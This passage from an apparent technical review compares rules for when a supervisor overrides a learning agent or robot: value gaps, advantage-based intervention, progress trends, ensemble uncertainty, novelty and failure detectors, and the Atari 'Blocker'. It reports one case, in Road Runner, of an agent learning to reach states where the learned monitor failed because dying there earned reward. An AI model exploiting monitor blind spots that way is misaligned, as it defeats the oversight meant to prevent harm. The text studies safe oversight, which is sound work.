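Both limits are loose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 100 in total, and $H-\kappa$ is 0.01. With the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as before, the divergence limit is about 1,131, which is above 100 and so guarantees nothing. The value-gap limit is lower, at 40, but only because the threshold is small. With a threshold of 1.2 and overrides on 5% of steps, roughly the settings of the driving tests, it is 114. In those tests, arriving earned 20 points on top of rewards for speed and distance.

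The divergence limit works in both directions, so it also caps how far the mixture can outperform the expert. Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that a divergence rule ties performance to the expert's. A cap of 1,131 is weak evidence for that. The overtaking case is more convincing, because there the rule blocks each improvement the agent attempts.

The value-gap rule can also cover safety if the designer subtracts a penalty for each violation from the reward. However, the limit on violations then rises with the mixture's success. If the penalty is 10 points per violation and the mixture earns 30 points more than the expert, the rule allows three more violations. A separate risk limit prevents good progress from offsetting danger in this way.

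### Tests with good and poor experts

Xue and colleagues trained ten value networks on 50,000 steps of an expert driving with random noise added to its actions. The rule they tested overrides the agent if the average value gap exceeds 1.2, or if the variance of the ten estimates for the agent's actions exceeds 2.5. The variance check is meant to catch situations that the networks have not learned about.

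In MetaDrive, a driving simulator that Peng and colleagues also used, the experts were copies of one program saved at three stages of training, when its driving was good, medium and poor. Agents trained with TS2C reached a similar level under all three experts within 200,000 steps and surpassed the medium and poor ones. Agents trained with the divergence rule from Peng and colleagues stayed close to the level of those weaker experts. So did agents trained with Importance Advising, an older method that brings in the expert whenever the values of its possible actions differ widely. TS2C also led to fewer crashes and lane departures during training than either of the other two methods.

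The divergence rule worked especially poorly with an expert that was trained by a different algorithm and varied its choices less. Fewer of the agent's actions were likely under that expert's policy, so the rule overrode the agent constantly. The value-gap rule was unaffected because it doesn't use the expert's action probabilities.

Results were mixed in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On Hopper and Walker, two tasks with simulated legged robots, TS2C did well and the divergence rule struggled. On Pendulum, the divergence rule had the best results. Xue and colleagues explain that the pendulum has only one control and that its imperfect expert needed only slight adjustment. When the best action is always close to the expert's, staying close to the expert works well and avoids the errors of a learned value function.

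These comparisons don't isolate the value test, because TS2C also triggers on variance. When Xue and colleagues removed the ensemble of networks, performance fell, although changing the variance threshold made little difference. A version of TS2C with a divergence test in place of the value test performed poorly, which is more direct evidence of the value test's effect. Each result is an average of only four training runs.

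### Danger relative to the fallback

A value gap compares the agent with an expert who should be reasonably good at the task. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, need only a fallback that is safe from the starting position, even if it never gets anything done. Their method, SAILR, overrides when

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta.$$

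Here $\mu$ is the fallback policy. $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is the estimated discounted probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ and the fallback then takes over, and $\bar{Q}(s,\mu)$ is the same probability if the fallback takes over immediately. The difference $\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu)$ is an advantage measured in probability of failure, so a positive value means the agent's action is riskier than an immediate takeover.

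Wagener and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first concerns safety. While the rule is active, the discounted probability of failure is at most

$$\bar{Q}(\text{start},\mu) + \frac{\eta+\sigma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\sigma$ allows for estimates that are too optimistic. If $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are both zero, the agent is no more likely to fail than the fallback would be from the same starting position. But the allowance adds up quickly. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, keeping the added probability of failure to one percentage point requires $\eta+\sigma$ to be no more than 0.0001. Wagener and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0, 0.08 or 0.2 in different experiments. At 0.08 the added term is at least 8, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, the guarantee is then empty.

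With $\eta$ at 0.08, risk can build up gradually without triggering an override. For example, an agent can take ten steps that each raise the risk by 0.05 and reach a risk of 0.5. A risk limit of 0.1 would stop it at the third step.

The other guarantee concerns performance after training, when the rule is gone. The agent has learned in a version of the task where each override ends the attempt with a penalty. If it has learned that version to within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, it falls short of the best policy for the real task by at most

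$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}P + \varepsilon,$$

where $P$ is the discounted probability that the rule would override the best policy at some point. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.99, a $P$ of 1% costs at most 2 points out of a possible 100. At 50% the limit reaches 100 and promises nothing. A rule that often blocks the best way of doing a task can therefore prevent the agent from learning it. The trained agent's safety also stays close to the fallback's, with $\varepsilon$ added to the earlier limit.

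Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One was a point that earned rewards for following a circle at speed, although parts of the circle were out of bounds. Its fallback was to brake. The other was a running "half-cheetah" that had to keep one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1.0. They trained each method 10 times on the point robot and 8 times on the half-cheetah.

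SAILR had far fewer violations during training than three established methods for learning under safety constraints. On the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer, and its trained agents got about as much reward as those from one of the three. Another of the three filters actions with a learned safety critic, but it also trains the agent differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether an advantage rule is better than a risk limit.

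SAILR still worked when its estimates were somewhat wrong. The half-cheetah's fallback planned 16 steps ahead with a model of the robot's body, and SAILR worked even when the model's mass was 12 instead of the correct 14. It also worked when the point robot's model had half the true mass. Both results relied on a safety margin, created by having the cost start to rise before the robot reached the forbidden region.

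When Wagener and colleagues removed the margin on the point robot and counted only actual violations, only the version with an accurate model both trained safely and earned high returns. With the wrong mass in the model and no margin, violations accumulated and the agent's learning became unstable.

### When nothing can help

Case D, the aircraft in the valley, shows how the advantage rule differs from the risk limit. The table adds two related situations and counts a crash as a risk of 1 no matter how soon it happens. The risk limit is again 0.1, and the advantage threshold is 0.08.

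| Situation | Risk of agent's action | Risk of fallback | Risk limit | Advantage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the valley mouth, agent flies in, fallback would turn away | 1 | 0 | Override | Override |
| Inside, no escape (case D) | 1 | 1 | Override | Pass |
| Inside, agent's turn may clear the ridge, fallback's climb will not | 0.7 | 1 | Override | Pass |

In case D, the risk limit overrides the agent at every step until the crash, even though overriding changes nothing. The advantage rule does not override, because the difference is zero. The value-gap rule does not override either if the expert would also crash.

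Overriding an action that is unlikely to succeed can still do harm. In the last row, the agent has found a manoeuvre that might work, and the risk limit replaces it with one that certainly won't. Wagener and colleagues similarly argue that a fallback that is safe from the starting position may be useless in some rarely visited states, where a learning agent should be free to try something else.

An advantage rule with a threshold of zero or more always permits at least one action, since the safest available action can't be more dangerous than the fallback's average choice. A risk limit, however, can forbid every action. In case D, the rule from Srinivasan and colleagues would discard every proposal, leaving none to draw. *WAtcher* handles this by stopping the robot after three overrides in a row, which works for an arm on a table but not for an aircraft.

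However, the advantage rule gives no warning when the situation is hopeless. If a human could do something that the fallback can't, such as closing a road or evacuating a building, the system also needs the absolute risk. It can then use the advantage to decide whether to replace the action and the absolute risk to decide whether to alert someone.

Two robotics papers from October 2026 also compare the agent's action with the alternatives. *ForkCast* (2026) predicts how much progress a robot would make if it carried on and if it tried each of several repairs, including moving the camera for a better view. It compares these predictions directly, without a separate failure detector or threshold, so it resembles an advantage rule with $\eta = 0$ that measures progress instead of danger.

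*RESCUE* (2026) uses the same idea to evaluate alarms. It restores the robot and its policy to a saved state and compares interventions by the cost of completing the task from there. This avoids the usual problem that nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. Its results support judging a monitor together with the intervention it triggers, because correctly predicting a failure is of little use if the intervention doesn't improve the outcome.

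### Overriding when progress stalls

None of these rules reliably catches the car that stands still, because it is in no danger and each wasted step lowers the value too little to create a value gap. A supervisor could instead override whenever the estimated value is low, but Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that this is unreliable for robots, because value often dips briefly when a robot makes contact with an object, lines it up or adjusts its grip.

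Their program, the predecessor of UniIntervene++, looks at the trend instead. Let $V_t$ be the estimated progress at step $t$, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion, and $\Delta V_t$ the change since the previous step. The signal is

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\,\big(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}\big).$$

Each term is the shortfall from an expected gain of 0.005 per step, and recent steps count more. Suppose the robot is at 0.3. If it has made no progress for eight steps, $R_t$ is about 0.02. If it gained 0.01 on each of seven steps and then lost 0.01 on the eighth, $R_t$ is about −0.006, because the earlier gains outweigh the loss.

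A network predicts $R_t$, and the program converts the prediction into a score between 0 and 1. It overrides the AI's action when the score is at least 0.5, which corresponds to an $R_t$ of zero. By this formula, the program overrides when the weighted average gain of the last eight steps is at most 0.005. The factor $1-V_t$ changes the size of the signal but not its sign, so it has little effect on the decision near the threshold. After an override, the fallback steers the robot towards a promising position stored from an earlier attempt.

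Deng and colleagues added UniIntervene to an existing method in which a human corrects a learning robot, and tested it on five real tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. Average success after training rose from 81% to 88%, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. A rival program that predicted outright failures reached 77% success with 24.6% human control. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts per task, so the gain is seven extra successes in 100 attempts.

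On the two tasks tested without the trend calculation, success fell from 95% to 85% and the human share rose from 11.1% to 16.9%. This supports using a trend, although the number of attempts was again small.

The signal resembles the one Teegavarapu and colleagues inferred from human supervisors. It is also too slow to stop a sudden collision. In one 42-step insertion, UniIntervene stepped in at step 13. Deng and colleagues kept a human in reserve for unsafe and unfamiliar failures.

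### Where do the estimates come from?

All these rules need information that a divergence rule does not need. TS2C requires a numerical reward for the task, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work where none is available. Many real tasks, such as tidying a kitchen or answering a colleague's email, have no agreed score.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that it is easy to see when a robot has fallen but hard to specify in advance all the states that lead to a fall. UniIntervene requires only recordings labeled as successes or failures. Its target value rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt and stays at 0 throughout a failed one. This is crude, since a failed attempt may have gone well until its last step, but it avoids writing a reward by hand.

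Labels still require examples of failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues could stage collisions at low cost, but nobody can stage a few thousand fatal crashes to train a safety critic. Those examples have to come from simulations or milder accidents, and the critic's estimates may not be accurate for real fatal crashes.

A more serious objection is that value estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where an agent is perhaps most likely to need help. A network outputs a value even for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and if that value is too high, the supervisor won't override when it should. The problem is also worse early in training. *RECREG* (2026) lets the agent act only where a learned fallback is estimated to be safe enough, but it trains the agent and the fallback at the same time, so the rule can wrongly allow unsafe actions until its estimates improve.

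One response is to train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning, as TS2C does. In *SEVI* (2026), a paper on robots that learn by handling real objects, the switch to a recovery policy likewise depends on both the predicted risk and the critic's uncertainty about it.

Another approach is to make the estimates pessimistic. In one version of SAILR, Wagener and colleagues trained two networks to estimate the risk of the agent's action and two to estimate the risk of the fallback, then subtracted the lower fallback estimate from the higher action estimate. Suppose the estimates are 0.10 and 0.16 for the action and 0.05 and 0.09 for the fallback. The averages differ by 0.06, which is below a threshold of 0.08, but the pessimistic difference is 0.11 and triggers an override. *Guardian* (2025) also uses a low estimate from an ensemble when it learns the values of actions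 that its safety check allows.

Neither reply is complete. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, in which case they agree and even the most pessimistic estimate is wrong. The two value estimates in UniIntervene differed by less than 0.003 on recordings held back from training, which shows they are consistent on familiar tasks but is no evidence that they would disagree in new situations. Pessimism also raises false alarms wherever the estimates are uncertain but the agent is safe.

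### The ring, the drone and the deleted branches

A value-gap rule suits Case B in principle. Suppose that success is worth 1 point, with no discounting, and the expert threads the ring over the peg 95% of the time. If the agent moves slightly off target and wedges the ring, the expert can rescue the attempt only 40% of the time, so the gap is 0.55. The same small error in open space would leave the chance of success at 95% and the gap at zero.

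A safety critic might not trigger an override, because a wedged ring hurts nobody. It would work only if the designer had labelled an unfinished task as a failure, as in the risk estimate that ThriftyDAgger uses alongside its uncertainty signal. Even then, the network has to assign very different values to two almost identical movements, which requires many examples near the peg. UniIntervene would typically step in only after the ring had stuck and progress had stalled.

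In case C, the true risk in the padded hall is zero, so a supervisor with an accurate estimate would not override the drone. But the images are unfamiliar, so the estimate could be anything. The remedies for unfamiliar states make a false alarm more likely. For example, TS2C's variance check overrides the drone if the networks disagree, even when the value gap is zero.

In case E, the outcome depends on what the designer measures. If the reward is for removing old branches, deleting the shared ones earns the full reward, so a value-gap rule allows the command. Suppose instead that the designer counts unwanted deletion of shared work as a failure, and there is a 30% chance that the user meant only the branches on their own machine. The command then has a risk of 0.3, while a fallback that asks the user has a risk of almost zero. A risk limit of 0.1 and an advantage rule with a threshold of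 0.08 would both override the command.

The advantage rule suits this case because asking is an easy and safe fallback. However, the 30% figure is hard to obtain. A robot can repeat an insertion thousands of times to measure how often it fails, but vague requests to delete shared branches are rare, differ from one another, and seldom come with a record of what the user wanted.

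## Overriding when the agent is uncertain or the situation is new

A trigger rule can also directly detect unfamiliar states, where value estimates are least reliable, and trigger a request for help when the agent seems uncertain or its situation seems new. This kind of rule needs no task reward, and most versions need no examples of failure.

### What the agent is uncertain about

An agent can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. For example, if it has never driven on ice, its training gives it no good basis for choosing a steering angle. More training data would reduce this uncertainty, and an expert who has driven on ice can help immediately.

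Uncertainty can also come from the world, and is then called aleatoric. Suppose the warehouse cart from the earlier example can't detect whether a spill is blocking the short aisle, but has learned that this happens half the time. Its estimate is correct, and a supervisor who can't see into the aisle can't improve it. The risk may still justify an override, but only because the expected outcome is poor, which a value estimate already measures. If the supervisor has a camera in the aisle, they have information the cart lacks, so it makes sense for the cart to call them.

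Sometimes the agent has several good options. A car that can pass a traffic cone on either side may go left half the time and right the other half. Its choice is hard to predict, but both routes are safe, so a call for help would waste the supervisor's time.

Of these, only missing knowledge is in itself a reason to call the supervisor. But several good options are harmless only if the agent sticks to one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a robot may collide with its surroundings if its policy switches between conflicting actions. A car that starts to pass the cone on the left and then swerves right may hit it.

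### Disagreement among several networks

The best-known signal comes from training several networks to do the same job. They tend to agree where training data are plentiful and to diverge where data are scarce. If network $k$ of $K$ proposes action $a_k$, and $\bar{a}$ is the average proposal, the signal is the variance:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar{a})^2$$

*EnsembleDAgger* calls this variance the agent's doubt. Its full rule lets the agent act only if the doubt is at most $\chi$ and the average proposal is within a set distance of the expert's action. *CubeDAgger* (2025) uses the same rule but replaces the variance with the standard deviation, $\sigma$. The doubt test doesn't require the expert's action, so it can run automatically without calling anyone.

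The table shows five networks proposing steering angles, from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), with $\chi = 0.02$.

| Situation | Proposals | Average | Variance | Doubt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bend | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | Pass |
| Ice, absent from training | −0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.068 | Override |
| Cone, each network picks a side | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.154 | Override |
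| Cone, each network has learned the average | −0.01, 0, 0, 0, 0.01 | 0 | 0.00004 | Pass |

The test works on the bend and on the ice. In the third row, the variance is highest even though every network's plan is good. The override is a false alarm if the agent was following one network, because it would have passed the cone safely. If the agent was following the average, as in *EnsembleDAgger*, the override was justified, because the agent would have driven almost straight at the cone.

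The last row is worse because a simple network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the expert's actions. If the expert passes the cone on the left as often as on the right, all five networks learn to drive straight into it, and the variance between them is close to zero. Averaging is useful when the expert's actions vary only by chance. With enough data, the random variation cancels out, and the remaining disagreement between the networks mostly reflects missing knowledge.

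*EnsembleDAgger* compares the doubt test with a rule based on the true distance between the agent's action and the expert's. In one simulated pendulum experiment, both rules were set to let the agent act in the same share of states. The doubt test let it act in states close to those in the training data, while the distance rule let it act in scattered states, some of them dangerous, where the agent and the expert happened to agree.

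The other experiment tested five thresholds for each rule on a simulated running robot. The doubt test produced a better agent for the same loss of performance while the agent and the expert shared control. Performance meant distance covered, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety.

The argument for treating unfamiliar states as dangerous is that experts avoid danger, so their recordings contain few states near it. *EnsembleDAgger* acknowledges an exception for tasks in which the expert must often pass close to an unsafe state, which makes the dangerous states familiar.

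### Distance from the training data

A system can also measure directly how unusual an observation is. Let $f$ be a list of numbers that the agent's network computes from the observation, $\mu$ the average of that list over the training data, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu).$$

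For a single number, this is its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations and then squared. If the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, a reading of 11 is three standard deviations away and scores 9.

Other novelty detectors are trained networks. In random network distillation, one network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on familiar data. The second network's error is small on familiar observations and usually larger on unfamiliar ones. A density estimator instead learns from the training data how likely each observation is.

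*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine signals for detecting failures in robots that had learned from demonstrations. None of the signals required recordings of failures. The best signal for each task had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed attempts flagged and the share of successful attempts left alone, so guessing scores 50%. The best signal for each task was identified only after testing, so a designer who must choose one in advance should expect lower accuracy.

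The real robot's tasks were folding a towel and wiping up a spill. Some folding trials started with the towel crumpled beside an unfamiliar blue spatula, and some wiping trials used a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, most detectors did worse in these trials, and some flagged nearly every attempt, including the successful ones. Setting thresholds from successful attempts in the new conditions helped, but someone has to collect those attempts first. Xu and colleagues add that the successful attempts were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

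Detectors have more trouble with a new task than with a new towel. *Progress Probes $P^2$* tests detectors on six simulated tasks using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5. Three novelty detectors scored between 0.87 and 0.90 when trained on all six tasks, but between 0.63 and 0.67 when trained on three and tested on the other three.

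This is probably because everything in a new task is unfamiliar, whether the robot is doing well or badly. A signal that ignores the training data and measures how widely the robot's possible actions vary avoided this problem, scoring 0.79 on all tasks and 0.84 on unseen ones.

### Detectors for newer robot policies

Many recent robots use a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains. During training, the system adds noise to recorded actions and the network learns to remove it. Such a policy can learn to swerve left or right without averaging the two, which solves the problem in the last row of the steering table. But an ensemble of diffusion policies can still disagree at the cone, as in the third row.

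Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, use the policy's own training error as the signal, which requires only one policy. Once the policy has produced an action, the system adds fresh noise to it and measures how badly the network undoes it:

$$L(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\,\big\lVert f - f_\theta\big(s,\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,a+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\,t\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the action remains at noise level $t$, $f$ is the correct output and $f_\theta$ is the network's output. Both swerves occur in the training data, so both should have a low error. In most tasks, the robot called the expert when the error was above the 99th percentile of the training errors for one or two steps in a row.

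In one test, Lee and colleagues examined how having several good options affects an ensemble. A simulated robot learned to push a T-shaped block into position, either from one expert or from two who preferred to turn the block in opposite directions. The researchers recorded 100 attempts for each method and checked which attempts the signal flagged.

| Demonstrations | Signal | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
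|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | Diffusion error | 83% | 8% |
| One expert | Ensemble variance | 100% | 89% |
| Two experts | Diffusion error | 100% | 48% |
| Two experts | Ensemble variance | 29% | 10% |

With two experts, the ensemble missed most failures. Lee and colleagues suggest that the networks already disagreed on the training data, where either direction was fine. A threshold based on that disagreement is too high to detect real trouble. Having several good options can therefore cause missed failures as well as false alarms. The comparison between one expert and two is not exact, because the alarm settings also differed.

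Diffusion error has done less well elsewhere. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested it on $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Diffusion error had a balanced accuracy of 53%, barely better than guessing, while random network distillation reached 87%.

*SAFE* (2025) compares more signals on models of this kind, including on tasks that the detectors had not trained on. Some of these models produce actions as tokens, as a language model produces text. Signals based on the tokens' probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.62 on unseen tasks. They may have done poorly because probability can be spread across several actions when all of them are good, as well as when the model lacks knowledge. Variance among ten sampled actions scored 0.71, and the best distance measure scored 0.74. But the distance measures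 subtracted the distance to recorded failures from the distance to recorded successes, so they did not measure novelty alone.

Another signal is how much the robot changes its plan. These robots typically plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares the unused part of each plan with the plan that replaces it. Large, persistent disagreements suggest that the robot is wavering, which is what makes a choice between good options dangerous. The system raises an alarm if either this inconsistency or the Mahalanobis distance is too high. It adds only 1–2% to the time the robot needs to choose its movements.

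The case for combining inconsistency and distance is that they detect different failures. Inconsistency worked well when the robot became jerky, and distance worked well when it kept repeating a failed movement. Across six real tasks with about 80 attempts per policy, neither signal was always better.

In the simulated tests, however, inconsistency alone was slightly more accurate than inconsistency combined with distance. Seligmann and colleagues measured accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures caught. Inconsistency alone averaged 0.96 for the first policy and 0.75 for the second, while the combination averaged 0.94 and 0.72. Adding distance did produce earlier alarms for the first policy.

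### Novel or risky

Novelty detectors can miss danger in familiar places. Hoque and colleagues designed ThriftyDAgger around this problem. It calls the human if

$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Risk}(s,a) > \beta.$$

Novelty is the variance among five networks, averaged over the components of the action. Each network learns from a different random sample of the human's recorded steps. Risk is $1-Q_G(s,a)$, where $Q_G$ estimates the robot's chance of reaching its goal if it takes action $a$ and then follows its own policy. A second kind of network learns this estimate from the target

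$$Q_G(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state}\\ \gamma\,Q_G(s',\pi(s')) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ is the robot's policy. With $\gamma$ at 0.9999, a success that is certain but 175 steps away still counts as 0.98, so the estimate is close to a plain probability.

Because the two conditions are joined by "or", a novel state triggers a call whatever the risk estimate. The estimate therefore determines whether to call only in familiar states, which Hoque and colleagues argue are the only states where a learned risk estimate should be trusted.

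The main experiment used the ring-and-peg task from case B. Every interactive method began with the same 30 demonstrations, followed by 10,000 training steps split between the robot and a human. The robot then attempted the task 100 times without help. The last column counts the human's actions during the 10,000 training steps.

| Method | Who or what triggers the takeover | Successes in 100 | Human actions |
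|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73 | 4,153 |
| Without the novelty test | Risk | 49 | 2,555 |
| Without the risk test | Novelty | 49 | 936 |
| HG-DAgger | The human | 57 | 1,705 |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted distance from the human's action | 24 | 1,540 |

A robot that learned only from demonstrations, but from 45 instead of 30, also succeeded 24 times. SafeDAgger's calls therefore brought no visible benefit over extra demonstrations. Removing either test from ThriftyDAgger reduced its successes by 24, which supports using both.

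The comparison with human timing is weaker, because the trigger wasn't the only difference. In successful training attempts, ThriftyDAgger gathered an average of 43.6 human actions, about twice HG-DAgger's 20.3, partly because its hand-back rule keeps the human in control for longer. ThriftyDAgger's robot had more corrections to learn from, which may explain some or all of its lead.

Choosing better moments for human intervention does seem to help, since the number of corrections can't explain all the results in the table. The version with only the novelty test reached 49 successes with 936 human actions, while SafeDAgger reached 24 with 1,540.

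But ThriftyDAgger's lead over human timing disappeared on a block-stacking task. It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger, even though it had about 4,200 human actions to learn from and HG-DAgger had 2,900. On a real surgical robot that had to thread a cable around pegs, the two methods gathered similar amounts of correction, and ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger. Together, these results suggest that the automatic trigger is about as good as a person's timing.

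Hoque and colleagues also tested the trained ring-threading robots with a human available to help. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger each completed all 20 attempts. ThriftyDAgger completed 18 without its risk test and 12 without its novelty test. The novelty test may matter more when a human can help than the unaided results suggest, although 20 attempts is a small sample.

### Confident errors

The main weakness of uncertainty as a trigger is that an agent can be wrong without any sign of doubt. As with value estimates, networks trained on the same recordings can share a mistake, and then the variance between them is zero. Cai and colleagues compare ensemble variance with an expert's judgement on two simulated drives. In one, the variance triggered a call for help on a curve that the proficient agent could handle. In the other, it gave no warning of a novice agent's safety violation when the car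 in front turned suddenly. Practice doesn't necessarily fix this, since networks can come to agree on a bad action in a familiar state.

*SAFE* includes cases where a robot fails to grasp an object, then goes through the placing movement with an empty gripper. A robot can do this smoothly and in a familiar scene. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their combined detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, because neither its plans nor its internal features look unusual.

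Recent detectors also use information about outcomes. The one in *SAFE* learns from successful and failed attempts. It uses the robot model's internal activations, which tend to fall in the same region when the robot is failing, even on different tasks. Its average AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.78, against 0.74 for the best distance measure. In the tests in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, one version scored 0.93 with training on all tasks and 0.90 on unseen ones, while the novelty detectors fell below 0.7. The drawback is that training requires failed attempts. For the real-robot tests, the researchers collected 30 on each of 13 tasks.

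*Progress Probes $P^2$* avoids that cost by tracking progress, using only successful demonstrations. A simple linear formula estimates from the robot's activations how much of the task remains, as a fraction $\hat{\zeta}$. If successful demonstrations last $\mu_T$ steps on average, the signal at step $t$ is

$$\hat{\zeta} - \left(1-\frac{t}{\mu_T}\right).$$

Suppose successes take 100 steps on average. At step 60, 0.4 of the task should remain. If the estimate of what remains is 0.7, the robot is behind schedule by 0.3. This gap can reveal a robot that has stopped without showing uncertainty, but it also penalizes one that is slowly succeeding. The AUROC was 0.78 on six real tasks.

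Neither approach accounts for what the next movement will do. Liu and colleagues point out that a scene can look normal even when the proposed action would cause a failure. In their system, one network estimates the risk of failure from the current camera image. A second network predicts how the first network's internal summary of the scene will change after the planned movements, and the first network then scores that prediction. Either score can trigger an alarm. Like *SAFE*, the system must be trained on failures as well as successes.

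In tests on OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, the new system had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 81% for FIPER, an earlier method that combines novelty with action uncertainty. But the new system raised its first alarm on average 33% of the way through a failed attempt, while FIPER raised its first alarm 81% of the way through. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the attempt. The earlier alarm may be worth the lower accuracy if a human needs time to rescue the task.

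### Applying the rule to the test cases

In case A, the result depends on the training data. If the agent has often overtaken on clear roads, its networks agree and the rule correctly allows it to overtake. If the recordings include both drivers who overtake and drivers who wait, some networks may propose overtaking and others waiting. The variance is then high, so the rule raises a false alarm even though both actions are safe.

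A rule based only on novelty fails in Case B because the robot has seen the peg many times, so its networks can all predict the same slightly wrong movement. ThriftyDAgger's risk test is meant for this step, but it may react late. The risky states Hoque and colleagues illustrate include a ring already wedged against the peg. Stopping the movement before the ring wedges requires an estimate precise enough to distinguish a good placement from one that is slightly off.

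In case C, any detector that measures how unusual the drone's camera images are will raise a false alarm. An ensemble may do better if its networks have learned to ignore colour and lighting, since their flight commands can then agree. Adding ThriftyDAgger's risk test doesn't help, because novelty alone still triggers a call to the supervisor. Requiring both novelty and risk would prevent the false alarm only if the risk estimate were right, and there is little reason to trust that estimate in unfamiliar surroundings. It would also miss the error in case B, where nothing is novel.

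In case D, if the aircraft has never flown in such terrain, a novelty alarm at the valley entrance leaves time to turn away. But if it has flown safely through many wider valleys, the entrance may look familiar and not trigger the alarm. Once the aircraft is trapped, the level of uncertainty doesn't show whether any action could still help.

In case E, the agent lacks knowledge that the user could supply in one sentence. The usual signals may not detect this, because the delete command is common and the agent may give it a high probability. One option, which *SAFE* adapts from research on language models, is to sample several plans and group them by what they would do, so that differences in wording don't count. If seven of ten plans delete the shared branches and three delete only those on the user's machine, the entropy of the groups is 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups.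 If all ten delete the shared branches, the entropy is zero and the rule allows the command, even though the request is just as vague.

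## Overriding when a trained classifier sees danger

People can often recognise a dangerous action without being able to define danger or put a value on the outcome. A danger classifier copies that judgement. It estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that action $a$ is dangerous in state $s$, and the rule overrides the action when

$$D(s,a) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. The risk limits described earlier have the same form, but a safety critic learns from failures that actually happened. A danger classifier learns from labels that people gave to proposed actions, or follows written instructions about what to block, so nobody has to let a dangerous action go ahead in order to train it.

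### A network that imitates a person's blocks

The idea goes back to the 2017 Atari experiment by Saunders and colleagues. They counted one outcome in each of three games as a catastrophe: the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong, the agent shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and the agent losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

Two of the researchers acted as the supervisor. They slowed the game down, watched every frame for about four hours and blocked each catastrophic action. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. A network called the Blocker learned from the recordings which actions to block, then replaced the humans for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

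The aim is to miss almost no dangerous actions, even if that means false alarms. The method starts with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions too, and raises it until the agent can learn the game.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the supervised agents caused no catastrophes and still played well, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

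Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes were more varied. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The agent could score more points by dying and repeating the level, and by trial and error it reached a part of the screen that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. Value estimates are also unreliable in unfamiliar states. In Road Runner, the agent learned to reach such states because dying earned the most reward where the Blocker failed.

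Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from an average of 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a fiftieth of the 0.005 recorded without supervision. Since they changed only the labels, mislabelled frames had probably contributed to the failure. At the final rate, there would still be 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

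### The cost of labelling rare dangers

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how long a person has to watch before a classifier has enough examples:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

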